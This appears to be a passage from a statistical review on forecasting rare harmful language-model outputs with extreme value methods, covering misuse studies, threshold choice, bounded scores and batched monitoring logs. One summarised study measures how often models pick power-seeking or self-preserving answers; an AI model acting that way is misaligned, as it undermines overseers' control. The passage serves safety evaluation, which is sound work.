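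Suppose n = 1,000, the tenth-highest score is −2.0 (a probability of 0.06%) and σ = 0.2. The forecast for r = 10,000 is then −2.0 + 0.2 log 100 = −1.08, a probability of about 5%.

The tests used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries. Forecasts of the highest q covered deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful response covered deployments of 10,000 to 500,000. For misuse, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and four Claude models from 2024 answered them. For misaligned actions, the researchers varied the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and measured the probability that the model chose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a two-option question. The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The errors below are average absolute errors in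 orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest q in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries with q above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest q | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts with q above 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

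The comparison with the normal baseline shows that the ten highest scores predict the tail better than the whole sample does. It does not test the choice of shape, because the normal distribution also has γ = 0 in the limit.

Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest q for misuse were within one order of magnitude. If that share and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The results for 90,000 queries come from few deployments, since 100,000 queries allow only one deployment of that size for each topic and model.

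In a smaller test that came closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term from the harmful instructions. The average error in the highest q was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for taking the highest value in the evaluation set.

### A threshold fit aimed at a block maximum

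This method is POT with k = 10 and γ fixed at 0, the case that Cunnane analysed for floods. It estimates the worst query in a deployment, which is the maximum of a block of r observations, and BM describes that maximum directly. The queries are independent draws from one source, so θ = 1 and the threshold fit needs no correction for clustering. The level that one query in r exceeds is nearly the location parameter of the GEV distribution for blocks of r queries.

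The maximum varies around the GEV location with a standard deviation of 1.28σ, so even an analyst who knew the distribution exactly would make errors. That analyst's forecasts would be too low 63% of the time, because that share of block maxima lies above the location. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. For the level they forecast, the right comparison is 63% rather than the 50% they use, so their method is more biased towards overestimation than they suggest.

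Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace part of this to the regression, which treats the highest of n scores as the level that one query in n + 1 exceeds. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the rate is about one in 1.8n, so the fitted line is too steep. Regression is also less efficient. In large samples, its estimate of σ has twice the variance of the mean excess, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate when γ = 0.

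### What a fixed shape buys, and what it risks

Ten values are too few to estimate γ. With ML the standard error would be about 0.32, too large to distinguish a short tail with a finite end from a heavy one. The table shows how much fixing γ reduces the error. It uses the large-sample formulas for ML with k = 10, which are only rough for so few values. All entries are in units of σ.

| n | r | Standard error, γ fixed at 0 | Standard error, γ estimated | Forecast too low if γ = 0.1 | Forecast too high if γ = −0.1 |
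|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 2.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The standard errors assume that γ is 0, and the last two columns give the bias of the fixed-shape forecast if it is not. As with the shorter flood records, fixing the shape is the better choice for ten values even when γ differs from 0 by 0.1. But the bias does not show up in the fit, and if γ is positive, it makes the model look safer than it is.

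Jones and colleagues defend γ = 0 by analogy. A language model's training loss falls as a power of the computation spent, and picking the worst of r queries resembles optimization, so −log q for the worst query may fall as a power of r. The limit theorem does not favour γ = 0 over other values. The assumption also implies that, for every model and behaviour, the highest q approaches 1 in a large enough deployment. If no query can elicit some behaviour more than a fifth of the time, the forecast will eventually exceed that limit.

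Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into noise from having few scores, the effect of a curved tail, and the effect of rare kinds of input missing from the evaluation set. No choice of shape can correct the last of these. In one of their tests, adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of the inputs. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contains none of them 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one 94% of the time. When the evaluation set has none, its highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and neither BM nor POT can recover the missing group from them.

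This seems to happen with real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and scored each by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the deployment set of 2,050 prompts was only eight times as large as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues had generated all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, so their queries were probably more uniform than those of real users.

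Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until the line fits its tail. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. It also improved forecasts from a GP fit that the training had not used.

### Estimating the shape from toxicity scores

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated γ to test whether models with similar average toxicity and similar scores in their worst tenth could still differ in tail shape. Four open models completed prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark, a classifier gave each completion a toxicity probability, and Zhou fitted the GP distribution to the excesses.

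In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 exceedances, one model's estimate of γ was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.00. After Zhou added noise to the model's inputs, the estimate rose to 0.97. The standard error of that difference is about 0.26 by the large-sample formula, so sampling error alone could explain the rise of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. Every fit in the pilot had passed a goodness-of-fit test, so the test did not reveal this imprecision. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in γ between two models with 80% power takes at least 1,570 exceedances from each.

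A further error came from the scale of the scores, which are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. At the threshold that 5% of scores exceed, the shape estimates for the four models were between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. Most toxicity probabilities are tiny and a few are close to 1, so the excesses look heavy-tailed until they approach the limit. For Mistral-Nemo, a higher threshold gave an estimate of −1.01, because many of the remaining scores were clustered just below 1.

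Zhou then converted each probability s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With 300 exceedances per model, the estimates of γ became −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179, and the GP distribution passed the goodness-of-fit test for all four models. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, so BM and POT keep the same observations as before, but it changes γ and how fast the bias disappears.

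These estimates give some support to fixing γ at 0 on a suitable scale, but the intervals for the last two models exclude 0. For Mistral-Nemo, the fitted tail ends 5.6σ above the threshold, and an exponential fit would forecast a value beyond that end for deployments of more than about 70,000 prompts. That error is at least on the cautious side. The evidence also applies only partly to ψ, because the two scales nearly coincide for probabilities close to 1, but at a probability of 0.000001 ψ is −2.6 while Zhou's scale gives −13.8.

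Zhou's estimates of γ were uncertain even with 30,000 prompts. Each model's estimates varied across thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19. One pair of models appeared to differ at one of five thresholds, but not at the others. When Zhou scored the same completions by how improbable their words were under another model, the test rejected the GP distribution for every model.

Two searches of arXiv for work from 2025 onward found no study that applies both block maxima and peaks over threshold to the same language-model scores, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The choice between the methods for such data therefore has to be based on general theory and on simulations of other kinds of data.

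### Using the observed distribution

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the worst query without fitting a tail. It estimates q for complete harmful responses instead of a single sentence. The method samples from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and weights each response by how much more or less likely it is under the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated querying.

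They applied it to 7,725 queries, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and used a random 30% for evaluation and the rest as the deployment. Their estimate of the chance that at least one of r new queries has q above a level τ is

1 − F(τ)^r,

where F(τ) is the fraction of evaluation queries with q at or below τ. This matched the deployment set well at the levels they plotted. They mention the limit distributions of extreme value theory but state that they do not rely on them.

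The method therefore does not extrapolate. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds τ, the estimate is zero for every r. A true rate of 3 in 2,300 would still be compatible with that result, and at that rate at least one of the 5,400 deployment queries would almost certainly exceed τ. The split was also a mild test if it assigned paraphrases individually, because nearly every one of the 309 requests then had paraphrases on both sides, and the deployment consisted almost entirely of new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

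### Sampling towards the rare event

An analyst who can still query the model can generate inputs closer and closer to the failure instead of extrapolating. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for responses that run past a length limit or repeat themselves endlessly. The method draws 1,000 prompts from a defined distribution, keeps the 100 with the most extreme responses, and makes small random changes to these to obtain 900 new prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, until enough responses reach the target. The abstract's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies to cases where at least 10% of the first 200 prompts already produced the behaviour and simple counting was enough. Rarer behaviours took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6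 at medium reasoning effort, the estimated probability of a response of at least 6,000 tokens (word fragments) was 0.00023 after 3,700 evaluations. The same number of plain samples would have produced fewer than one such response on average. The method cannot be applied to a fixed set of scored outputs, because it needs a prompt distribution from which to draw new variants and a model that can answer them during the analysis. The probabilities refer to the constructed prompts, which are strings of 40 tokens chosen through another model's vocabulary, and not to what users type.

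## A worked budget of 3,000 model outputs

Suppose a developer samples 3,000 outputs from a language model, one per prompt, with the prompts drawn independently from the same source. A grader gives each output a continuous severity score, with higher scores for worse outputs. The developer wants to estimate the score that one output in 100,000 exceeds, so p = 0.00001. A sample of 3,000 contains 0.03 such outputs on average, so this score is almost certainly higher than any in the sample.

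We first assume that the tail is exactly exponential with scale σ, to separate sampling error from bias. The probability of exceeding a level then falls by a factor of e each time the level rises by σ, so an error of δσ in the level changes that probability by a factor of e^δ. If the target is the level that one output in 100,000 exceeds, about one output in 13,500 will exceed an estimate that is 2σ too low.

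BM splits the sample into 100 blocks of 30 and keeps the largest score in each. POT keeps the 100 largest scores overall, the same number as BM; the 165 largest, Cunnane's break-even figure; or the 300 largest, a tenth of the sample.

### Standard errors with and without the shape

If the developer knows that γ = 0, the variance formulas from the flood studies apply, with L = log(k/(np)) as the extrapolation distance. L is 8.11 for k = 100, 8.61 for k = 165 and 9.21 for k = 300.

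If the developer has to estimate γ, the variances grow. For POT with ML at γ = 0, the estimates of σ and γ have variances 2σ²/k and 1/k and covariance −σ/k. An error in σ moves the estimated level by L times that error, and an error in γ moves it by σL²/2 times that error. Adding σ²/k for the threshold gives

POT: σ²(1 + 2L² − L³ + L⁴/4)/k.

The BM counterpart comes from the information matrix of the GEV distribution, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their true values. Dombry and Ferreira print a formula for it in which several entries divide by γ, so at γ = 0 one has to take limits. For a scale of 1 these are:

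| | Location | Scale | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | −0.423 | 0.412 |
| Scale | −0.423 | 1.824 | 0.332 |
| Shape | 0.412 | 0.332 | 2.424 |

Inverting the matrix gives the variances and covariances of the three estimates, and the same calculation as for POT leads to

BM: σ²(1.249 + 0.673L + 0.395L² − 0.147L³ + 0.119L⁴)/k.

The L⁴ term dominates both formulas, and its coefficient for BM is less than half of that for POT. This is the lower variance of γ at equal k, carried over to the level. The results are:

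| Scores kept | Standard error, γ known to be 0 | As a factor on the probability | Standard error, γ estimated | As a factor on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 block maxima | 0.67σ | 2.0 | 2.17σ | 8.7 |
| 100 largest | 0.82σ | 2.3 | 2.61σ | 14 |
| 165 largest | 0.68σ | 2.0 | 2.32σ | 10 |
| 300 largest | 0.53σ | 1.7 | 1.99σ | 7.3 |

When γ has to be estimated, it takes about 215 exceedances instead of 165 to match 100 maxima. In the table, changing the method or the threshold changes the standard error by at most a third when γ is unknown, while having to estimate γ multiplies it by more than three. To bring the standard error for 300 exceedances from 1.99σ back down to 0.53σ, the developer would have to score nearly 14 times as many outputs, about 41,500, and keep a tenth of them.

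Even in the best row, a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors extends 3.9σ either side of the estimate, a factor of about 50 in probability. A level with a reported exceedance probability of one in 100,000 could have a true probability anywhere from one in 2,000 to one in 5 million.

### Bias

POT has no bias on an exponential tail, but the maximum of 30 exponential scores is only approximately GEV. According to the bias expansion from the earlier sections, the BM estimate is about 0.2σ too high when γ is estimated and 0.14σ too low when γ is fixed at 0. Shorter blocks reduce the variance but increase the bias. With γ estimated, blocks of 15 have a standard error of 1.8σ and a bias of 0.5σ, and blocks of 10 have a standard error of 1.6σ and a bias of 0.9σ. Their total errors are about 1.9σ and 1.8σ, slightly less than for POT with 300 exceedances. POT could in turn use a lower threshold, because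 the exponential tail allows any threshold. Neither method has an advantage here that would hold after a small change in the set-up.

Real scores may not have an exponential tail, and if they don't, fixing γ matters more than choosing between BM and POT. Suppose the scores are normal with standard deviation 1. One output in 100,000 then exceeds 4.26. An exponential fit to the 300 largest scores, with a threshold of 1.28 and a scale of 0.47, estimates this level as 5.64, which only about one output in 100 million exceeds. Overestimating the level is cautious, but the error is more than five times the fit's standard error.

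A GP fit does much better, although the normal distribution also has γ = 0 in the limit. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) fitted the GP distribution by ML to ten million normal observations above each of three thresholds. The fitted shape was −0.123 above the level that 10% of observations exceed, −0.117 at 5% and −0.088 at 1%. The fits stayed close to the true quantiles up to the value that about one exceedance in 10,000 exceeds, which is exactly how far the developer has to extrapolate from 300 exceedances. With γ = −0.123 and a scale that matches the average excess, the estimated level is 4.21. Its standard error is about 0.4 on the score scale, smaller than for an exponential tail, because the estimate varies less when the shape is negative.

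By the large-sample formulas, fixing γ at 0 with 300 exceedances gives a smaller mean squared error than estimating it only when the shape near the threshold is between about −0.05 and 0.08. Zhou estimated four shapes for toxicity on the log-odds scale, each from 300 exceedances, and one was inside this range. Each estimate had a standard error of about 0.05, so the developer can hardly tell from the data whether the shape is inside the range. A reasonable report therefore gives the level for a few fixed shapes as well as the fitted one. With 300 exceedances and the same threshold and σ, the level is 6.0σ above the threshold if γ = −0.1, 9.2σ if γ = 0 and 15.1σ if γ = 0.1.

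### Choosing k

The best k depends on quantities that cannot be estimated reliably from 3,000 scores. Belzile and Davison call estimates of the second-order parameter ρ far too noisy to be useful, and report that methods that fix ρ at a negative value are more stable.

Their review covers more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold. They applied most of them to 3,311 daily rainfall totals above 2 mm, recorded in Padua in the summers of 1878 to 2016, a sample almost the same size as the developer's. The procedures that fit a GP distribution kept between 34 and 663 values. Their estimates of γ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall ranged only from 108 to 125 mm. The procedures built on the Hill estimator gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm, which is a reason not to use an estimator that requires a positive γ when γ may be close to 0.

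The GP fits' agreement on the 100-year level is less reassuring for longer extrapolations, because a record of 139 summers already contains that level. A fit with 663 exceedances and γ = 0.08 gave 109.5 mm, and one with 100 exceedances and γ = 0.24 gave 124.6 mm. For the level exceeded on one wet day in 100,000, the same two fits give roughly 195 and 320 mm.

The usual tool is the parameter stability plot. The analyst fits the GP distribution at many thresholds t and plots γ and σ − γt, which should both stay constant above any threshold where the GP distribution holds. A related plot shows the average excess over each threshold, which should follow a straight line with slope γ/(1 − γ), or a flat one if the tail is exponential. Either plot can mislead, because estimates from nearby thresholds share most of their data and so look more stable than they are.

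With 3,000 scores the plots also have little power. The ML estimates of γ from the 100 and the 300 largest scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a change of 0.15 between them would not be alarming. However, a bias of 0.1 is enough to move the level by several σ. The plot can rule out a bad threshold but cannot confirm a good one. A stable estimate also does not guarantee that the distribution fits, so it is useful to add a quantile plot, which compares the largest scores with the values that the fitted distribution predicts for them.

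Automatic rules for choosing a threshold do not remove the difficulty. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, which estimated the value that one observation in 1,000 exceeds, no rule was best for every distribution, and many picked the lowest threshold available, which left 20% of the data above it. The threshold that gave the most accurate estimate for each simulated sample usually left 10% to 13%, or 300 to 390 scores out of 3,000.

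Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, propose one of the more direct rules for choosing a threshold. For each candidate, they resample the exceedances and refit the GP distribution, then select the threshold with the smallest average distance between sample and fitted quantiles. They also carry the uncertainty about the threshold through to the high quantile. An analyst who reports one fit at one threshold ignores that uncertainty. On the Padua data, their rule chose the lowest candidate threshold, with 663 exceedances.

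For the 3,000 outputs, 300 exceedances is a sensible starting point. The developer can repeat the fit with 100, 150, 200 and 450, and add BM fits with blocks of 10, 15, 30 and 60. Sliding blocks make the comparison across block sizes less erratic. The developer should report all the levels, because picking the one that looks most stable hides the uncertainty about k. If the levels drift steadily in one direction as the threshold rises, bias is the likely cause. By Belzile and Davison's rule of thumb, a fit needs at least 20 exceedances, so the ten highest scores that Jones and colleagues used would allow only a fit with γ fixed.

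### Intervals and fitting in small samples

The estimated level is not approximately normal, because it rises faster and faster as γ increases. A profile likelihood interval allows for this, unlike the interval of 1.96 standard errors either side, which assumes normality. For each candidate level x, the analyst finds the best-fitting GP distribution with the wanted quantile fixed at x. The interval contains every x whose fit has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the overall maximum.

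Suppose the 300 excesses are spaced exactly as an exponential distribution predicts. The profile interval then extends about 2.5σ below the estimated level and 6.9σ above it, while the symmetric interval extends 3.9σ either way. The symmetric interval therefore leaves out high levels that the data do not exclude, and those levels matter most for safety. A profile interval can be computed the same way for a BM fit, with one more parameter to maximize over.

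The choice between ML and PWM depends on how many values the analyst keeps. ML estimates can have a large bias in small samples, whereas PWM averages are linear in the observations and behave better. For exponential excesses, a standard expansion shows that ML underestimates γ on average by about 3/k, which is 0.03 for 100 exceedances and 0.01 for 300. PWM underestimates it by about 0.7/k if the ranks in the weighted average are divided by k − 1 instead of k. But the variance of PWM is a third larger, so by this calculation PWM has the smaller mean squared error for γ only below about 26 exceedances. With 300 exceedances, using PWM instead of ML raises the standard error of the level from 2.0σ to 2.3σ.

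ML is therefore the better choice for POT at this sample size. The choice is different for BM with long blocks, because blocks of 100 leave only 30 maxima, and PWM did better in Caires's simulations for records of fewer than 50 blocks. If the ML and PWM fits to the same scores differ by much more than their standard errors, the analyst should look for a numerical failure or an odd feature of the scores before choosing between them.

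### Ties and coarse grades

Many graders are language models that return a whole number from 1 to 10. Suppose such a grader gives 6 outputs a 10, 40 a 9, 250 an 8 and the rest lower grades. POT can keep 6, 46 or 296 outputs, but no number in between. BM with blocks of 30 produces a maximum of 10 in about 6 blocks, 9 in 31, 8 in 59 and a lower grade in the remaining 4.

A routine fit to such data can give an impossible result. If the threshold is 8, the excesses are forty ones and six twos. PWM gives γ = −6.2 and a tail that ends at 9.3, although six outputs scored 10. Belzile and Davison recommend treating rounded data as intervals, so that a grade of 9 means only that the underlying severity was between 8.5 and 9.5. The likelihood then uses the probability of that interval instead of the density at 9.

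With the threshold at 7.5, the interval method gives a plausible γ of −0.05. If three of the outputs graded 9 had been graded 10, it would have given 0.08. The method estimates two parameters from the counts in three grades, one of which has six outputs.

Extrapolation is also pointless when the scale ends at 10, since no output can score higher. The useful quantity is the probability of a 10, which can be estimated by counting. Here it is 6 in 3,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.07% to 0.44%. To estimate anything rarer, the developer needs a finer score, such as the probability that the grader assigns to the top grade or the average of many gradings. Mild rounding, for example to two decimals on a scale where σ is about 1, does little harm. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, rounding had little effect on the choice of threshold. It does rule out estimators that use the logarithm of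 gaps between neighbouring values, because a tie makes the gap zero.

### Scores with an upper limit

Some continuous scores are also bounded. Eshra and colleagues measure repetition by finding the fraction of distinct sequences among all sequences of two tokens in a response, then doing the same for three and four tokens. They multiply the three fractions and subtract the product from 1, so the score runs from 0, when nothing repeats, to 1.

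Near such a limit, the probability that a score s is within u of 1 is often roughly proportional to u^α. The tail index is then γ = −1/α, and ML has its usual properties only if α is above 2. Uniform scores have α = 1, and scores that pile up near 1 have a smaller α, so a fit on the raw scale can fail. When γ is below −1, the GP density becomes infinite at its upper endpoint. The likelihood then increases without bound as the fitted endpoint approaches the largest score, so software has to search for a local maximum instead.

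Converting the score to y = −log(1 − s) solves the problem. The probability that the converted score exceeds y is then proportional to e^(−αy), an exponential tail with γ = 0 and σ = 1/α. Log-odds have the same effect, because the two scales agree for scores near 1. This is a better reason to expect a shape near 0 on a converted scale than the analogy with training losses, but it holds only if scores can approach 1. If the worst response the model can produce scores 0.8, the converted score also has a finite upper limit.

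Suppose severity is the number of tokens and the system cuts off every response at a maximum length, which 20 of the 3,000 responses reach. For these 20, the developer knows only that the full length would have been at least the limit, so the likelihood should use the probability of exceeding the limit in place of the density. If γ is known to be 0, the ML estimate of σ is the sum of the 300 excesses divided by 280, the number of those 300 responses that were not cut off. Dividing by 300 instead makes the estimate of σ about 7% too small and the estimated level about 0.6σ too low.

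The cut affects BM more, because about 18 of the 100 block maxima would be at the limit, compared with 20 of the 300 exceedances. With either method, the extrapolated length describes a deployment with a higher limit, because no response can exceed the present one.

### Several outputs for each prompt

Developers often sample several outputs from each prompt, because sampling is random and the same prompt can produce both harmless and harmful answers. Suppose the 3,000 outputs consist of ten from each of 300 prompts. Outputs from the same prompt tend to have similar scores, so they form clusters like those in a dependent series.

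POT remains valid on all 3,000 scores for estimating how often a single output exceeds a level, but the standard errors in the table are too small. Suppose the 300 largest scores come from 80 prompts, with three each from 60 of them and six each from 20. If excesses from the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the variance would be multiplied by the sum of the squared counts divided by 300, which is 1,260/300 = 4.2, and the standard error would roughly double. The true factor lies between 1 and 4.2. The developer can estimate it by repeatedly drawing 300 prompts with replacement, keeping all the outputs for each, and refitting on each new sample.

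For BM, the ten outputs to each prompt form a natural block. The maxima of different prompts are independent and describe the worst of ten outputs to a new prompt. Converting the result to a probability for a single output requires the extremal index θ, which here ranges from 1, if bad outputs occur singly, to 0.1, if all ten are bad together. Longer blocks should contain whole prompts, because shuffling the outputs first would scatter those from one prompt over several blocks and make the blocks' maxima dependent.

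The grouped design can miss rare kinds of prompt because it uses only 300 prompts, and no method of analysis can fix this. If a dangerous kind makes up one in 1,000 of the prompts in use, a sample of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none of that kind, compared with 5% for a sample of 3,000 separate prompts. For the same budget, a developer who wants to know about new prompts should use each prompt once.

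Repeated sampling instead measures how often one known prompt produces a harmful answer. If the developer can modify the model, importance sampling is an alternative to extrapolation for this purpose. Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain a harmful output only about one time in 20. Eshra and colleagues removed the variation between samples by always taking the model's most probable next token, so each prompt had exactly one response and the estimated probability referred to prompts alone. The developer therefore has to decide whether a level exceeded by "one output in 100,000" refers to prompts, samples from one prompt, or both.

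### When only the worst output of each batch survives

A monitoring system may score every output but store only the worst score in each batch of 30. With 3,000 outputs this leaves 100 maxima, and POT can no longer be applied to the individual scores. BM gives the standard errors in the first row of the table. Judged by variance alone, the developer loses little compared with using 300 exceedances, since the standard error is 2.17σ instead of 1.99σ. However, the developer can no longer use shorter blocks or check the fit below the maxima. The developer can still merge pairs of batches to see whether the estimates change with longer blocks.

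The loss grows quickly with batch size. If the system had stored only the largest output from each batch of 300, ten maxima would remain. The standard error would be about 3.5σ with γ estimated and 1.6σ with γ fixed, and these large-sample formulas understate the error for so few values.

The log also has to record how many outputs each batch contained. Calculating a single-output probability requires the batch size r, and maxima from batches of different sizes have different distributions. At γ = 0, doubling the batch size raises the location by σ·log 2. The likelihood can account for this by adjusting each maximum's location for its batch size, which adds no parameters to estimate. Without the counts, the maxima describe only batches like those in the log.

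Blocks can be the better choice even when every score has been kept. Ferreira and de Haan give as examples data with seasonal cycles and data that are dependent within blocks but not between them. A deployed model may receive different prompts by day and by night, and its outputs within one conversation depend on one another. A block of a whole day covers the cycle and keeps each conversation together, apart from those that run past midnight. Bücher and Zhou's advice to use BM for return levels also applies to questions about days or batches, such as how bad the worst output of a day will be once in 1,000 days. When the outputs are independent, BM has no such advantage, because the analyst can use the probability p that one output exceeds a level to calculate the probability that at least one of r outputs does, 1 − (1 − p)^r.

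### A method for each situation

| Situation | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All scores kept, one output per prompt | POT with ML, starting from about 300 exceedances | The threshold can move freely, and every score can serve as a check on the fit |
| Several outputs per prompt, question about single outputs | POT on all scores, with errors from resampling whole prompts | Dependence widens the error but leaves the target unchanged |
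| Question about the worst output for a prompt, batch or day, with dependence inside it | BM with that unit as the block | The fit describes the unit directly and needs no estimate of clustering |
| Only the worst output of each batch kept | BM with ML, or PWM below about 50 batches | The individual scores below the maxima no longer exist |
| Bounded continuous scores | Convert the scores first, then choose as above | ML can fail near a hard upper limit |
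| Whole-number grades with few levels | Neither; count the top grades | The scale has no values beyond the top grade to extrapolate to |
| Fewer than about 20 usable extremes | Neither method with a free shape; fix γ at several values | The error in an estimated shape would swamp the result |

The first row is a default for practical reasons. With POT, the developer can change the amount of data by one score at a time, the published tools for choosing k are mostly for thresholds, and the fit gives the probability for a single output, which is the quantity needed here. On the exponential example, POT with 300 exceedances has about the same total error as BM with short blocks, and averaging over all blocks, as Oorschot and Zhou propose, might do slightly better than either. If a BM fit to the same 3,000 scores gives a very different level, that is a reason to widen the reported range.
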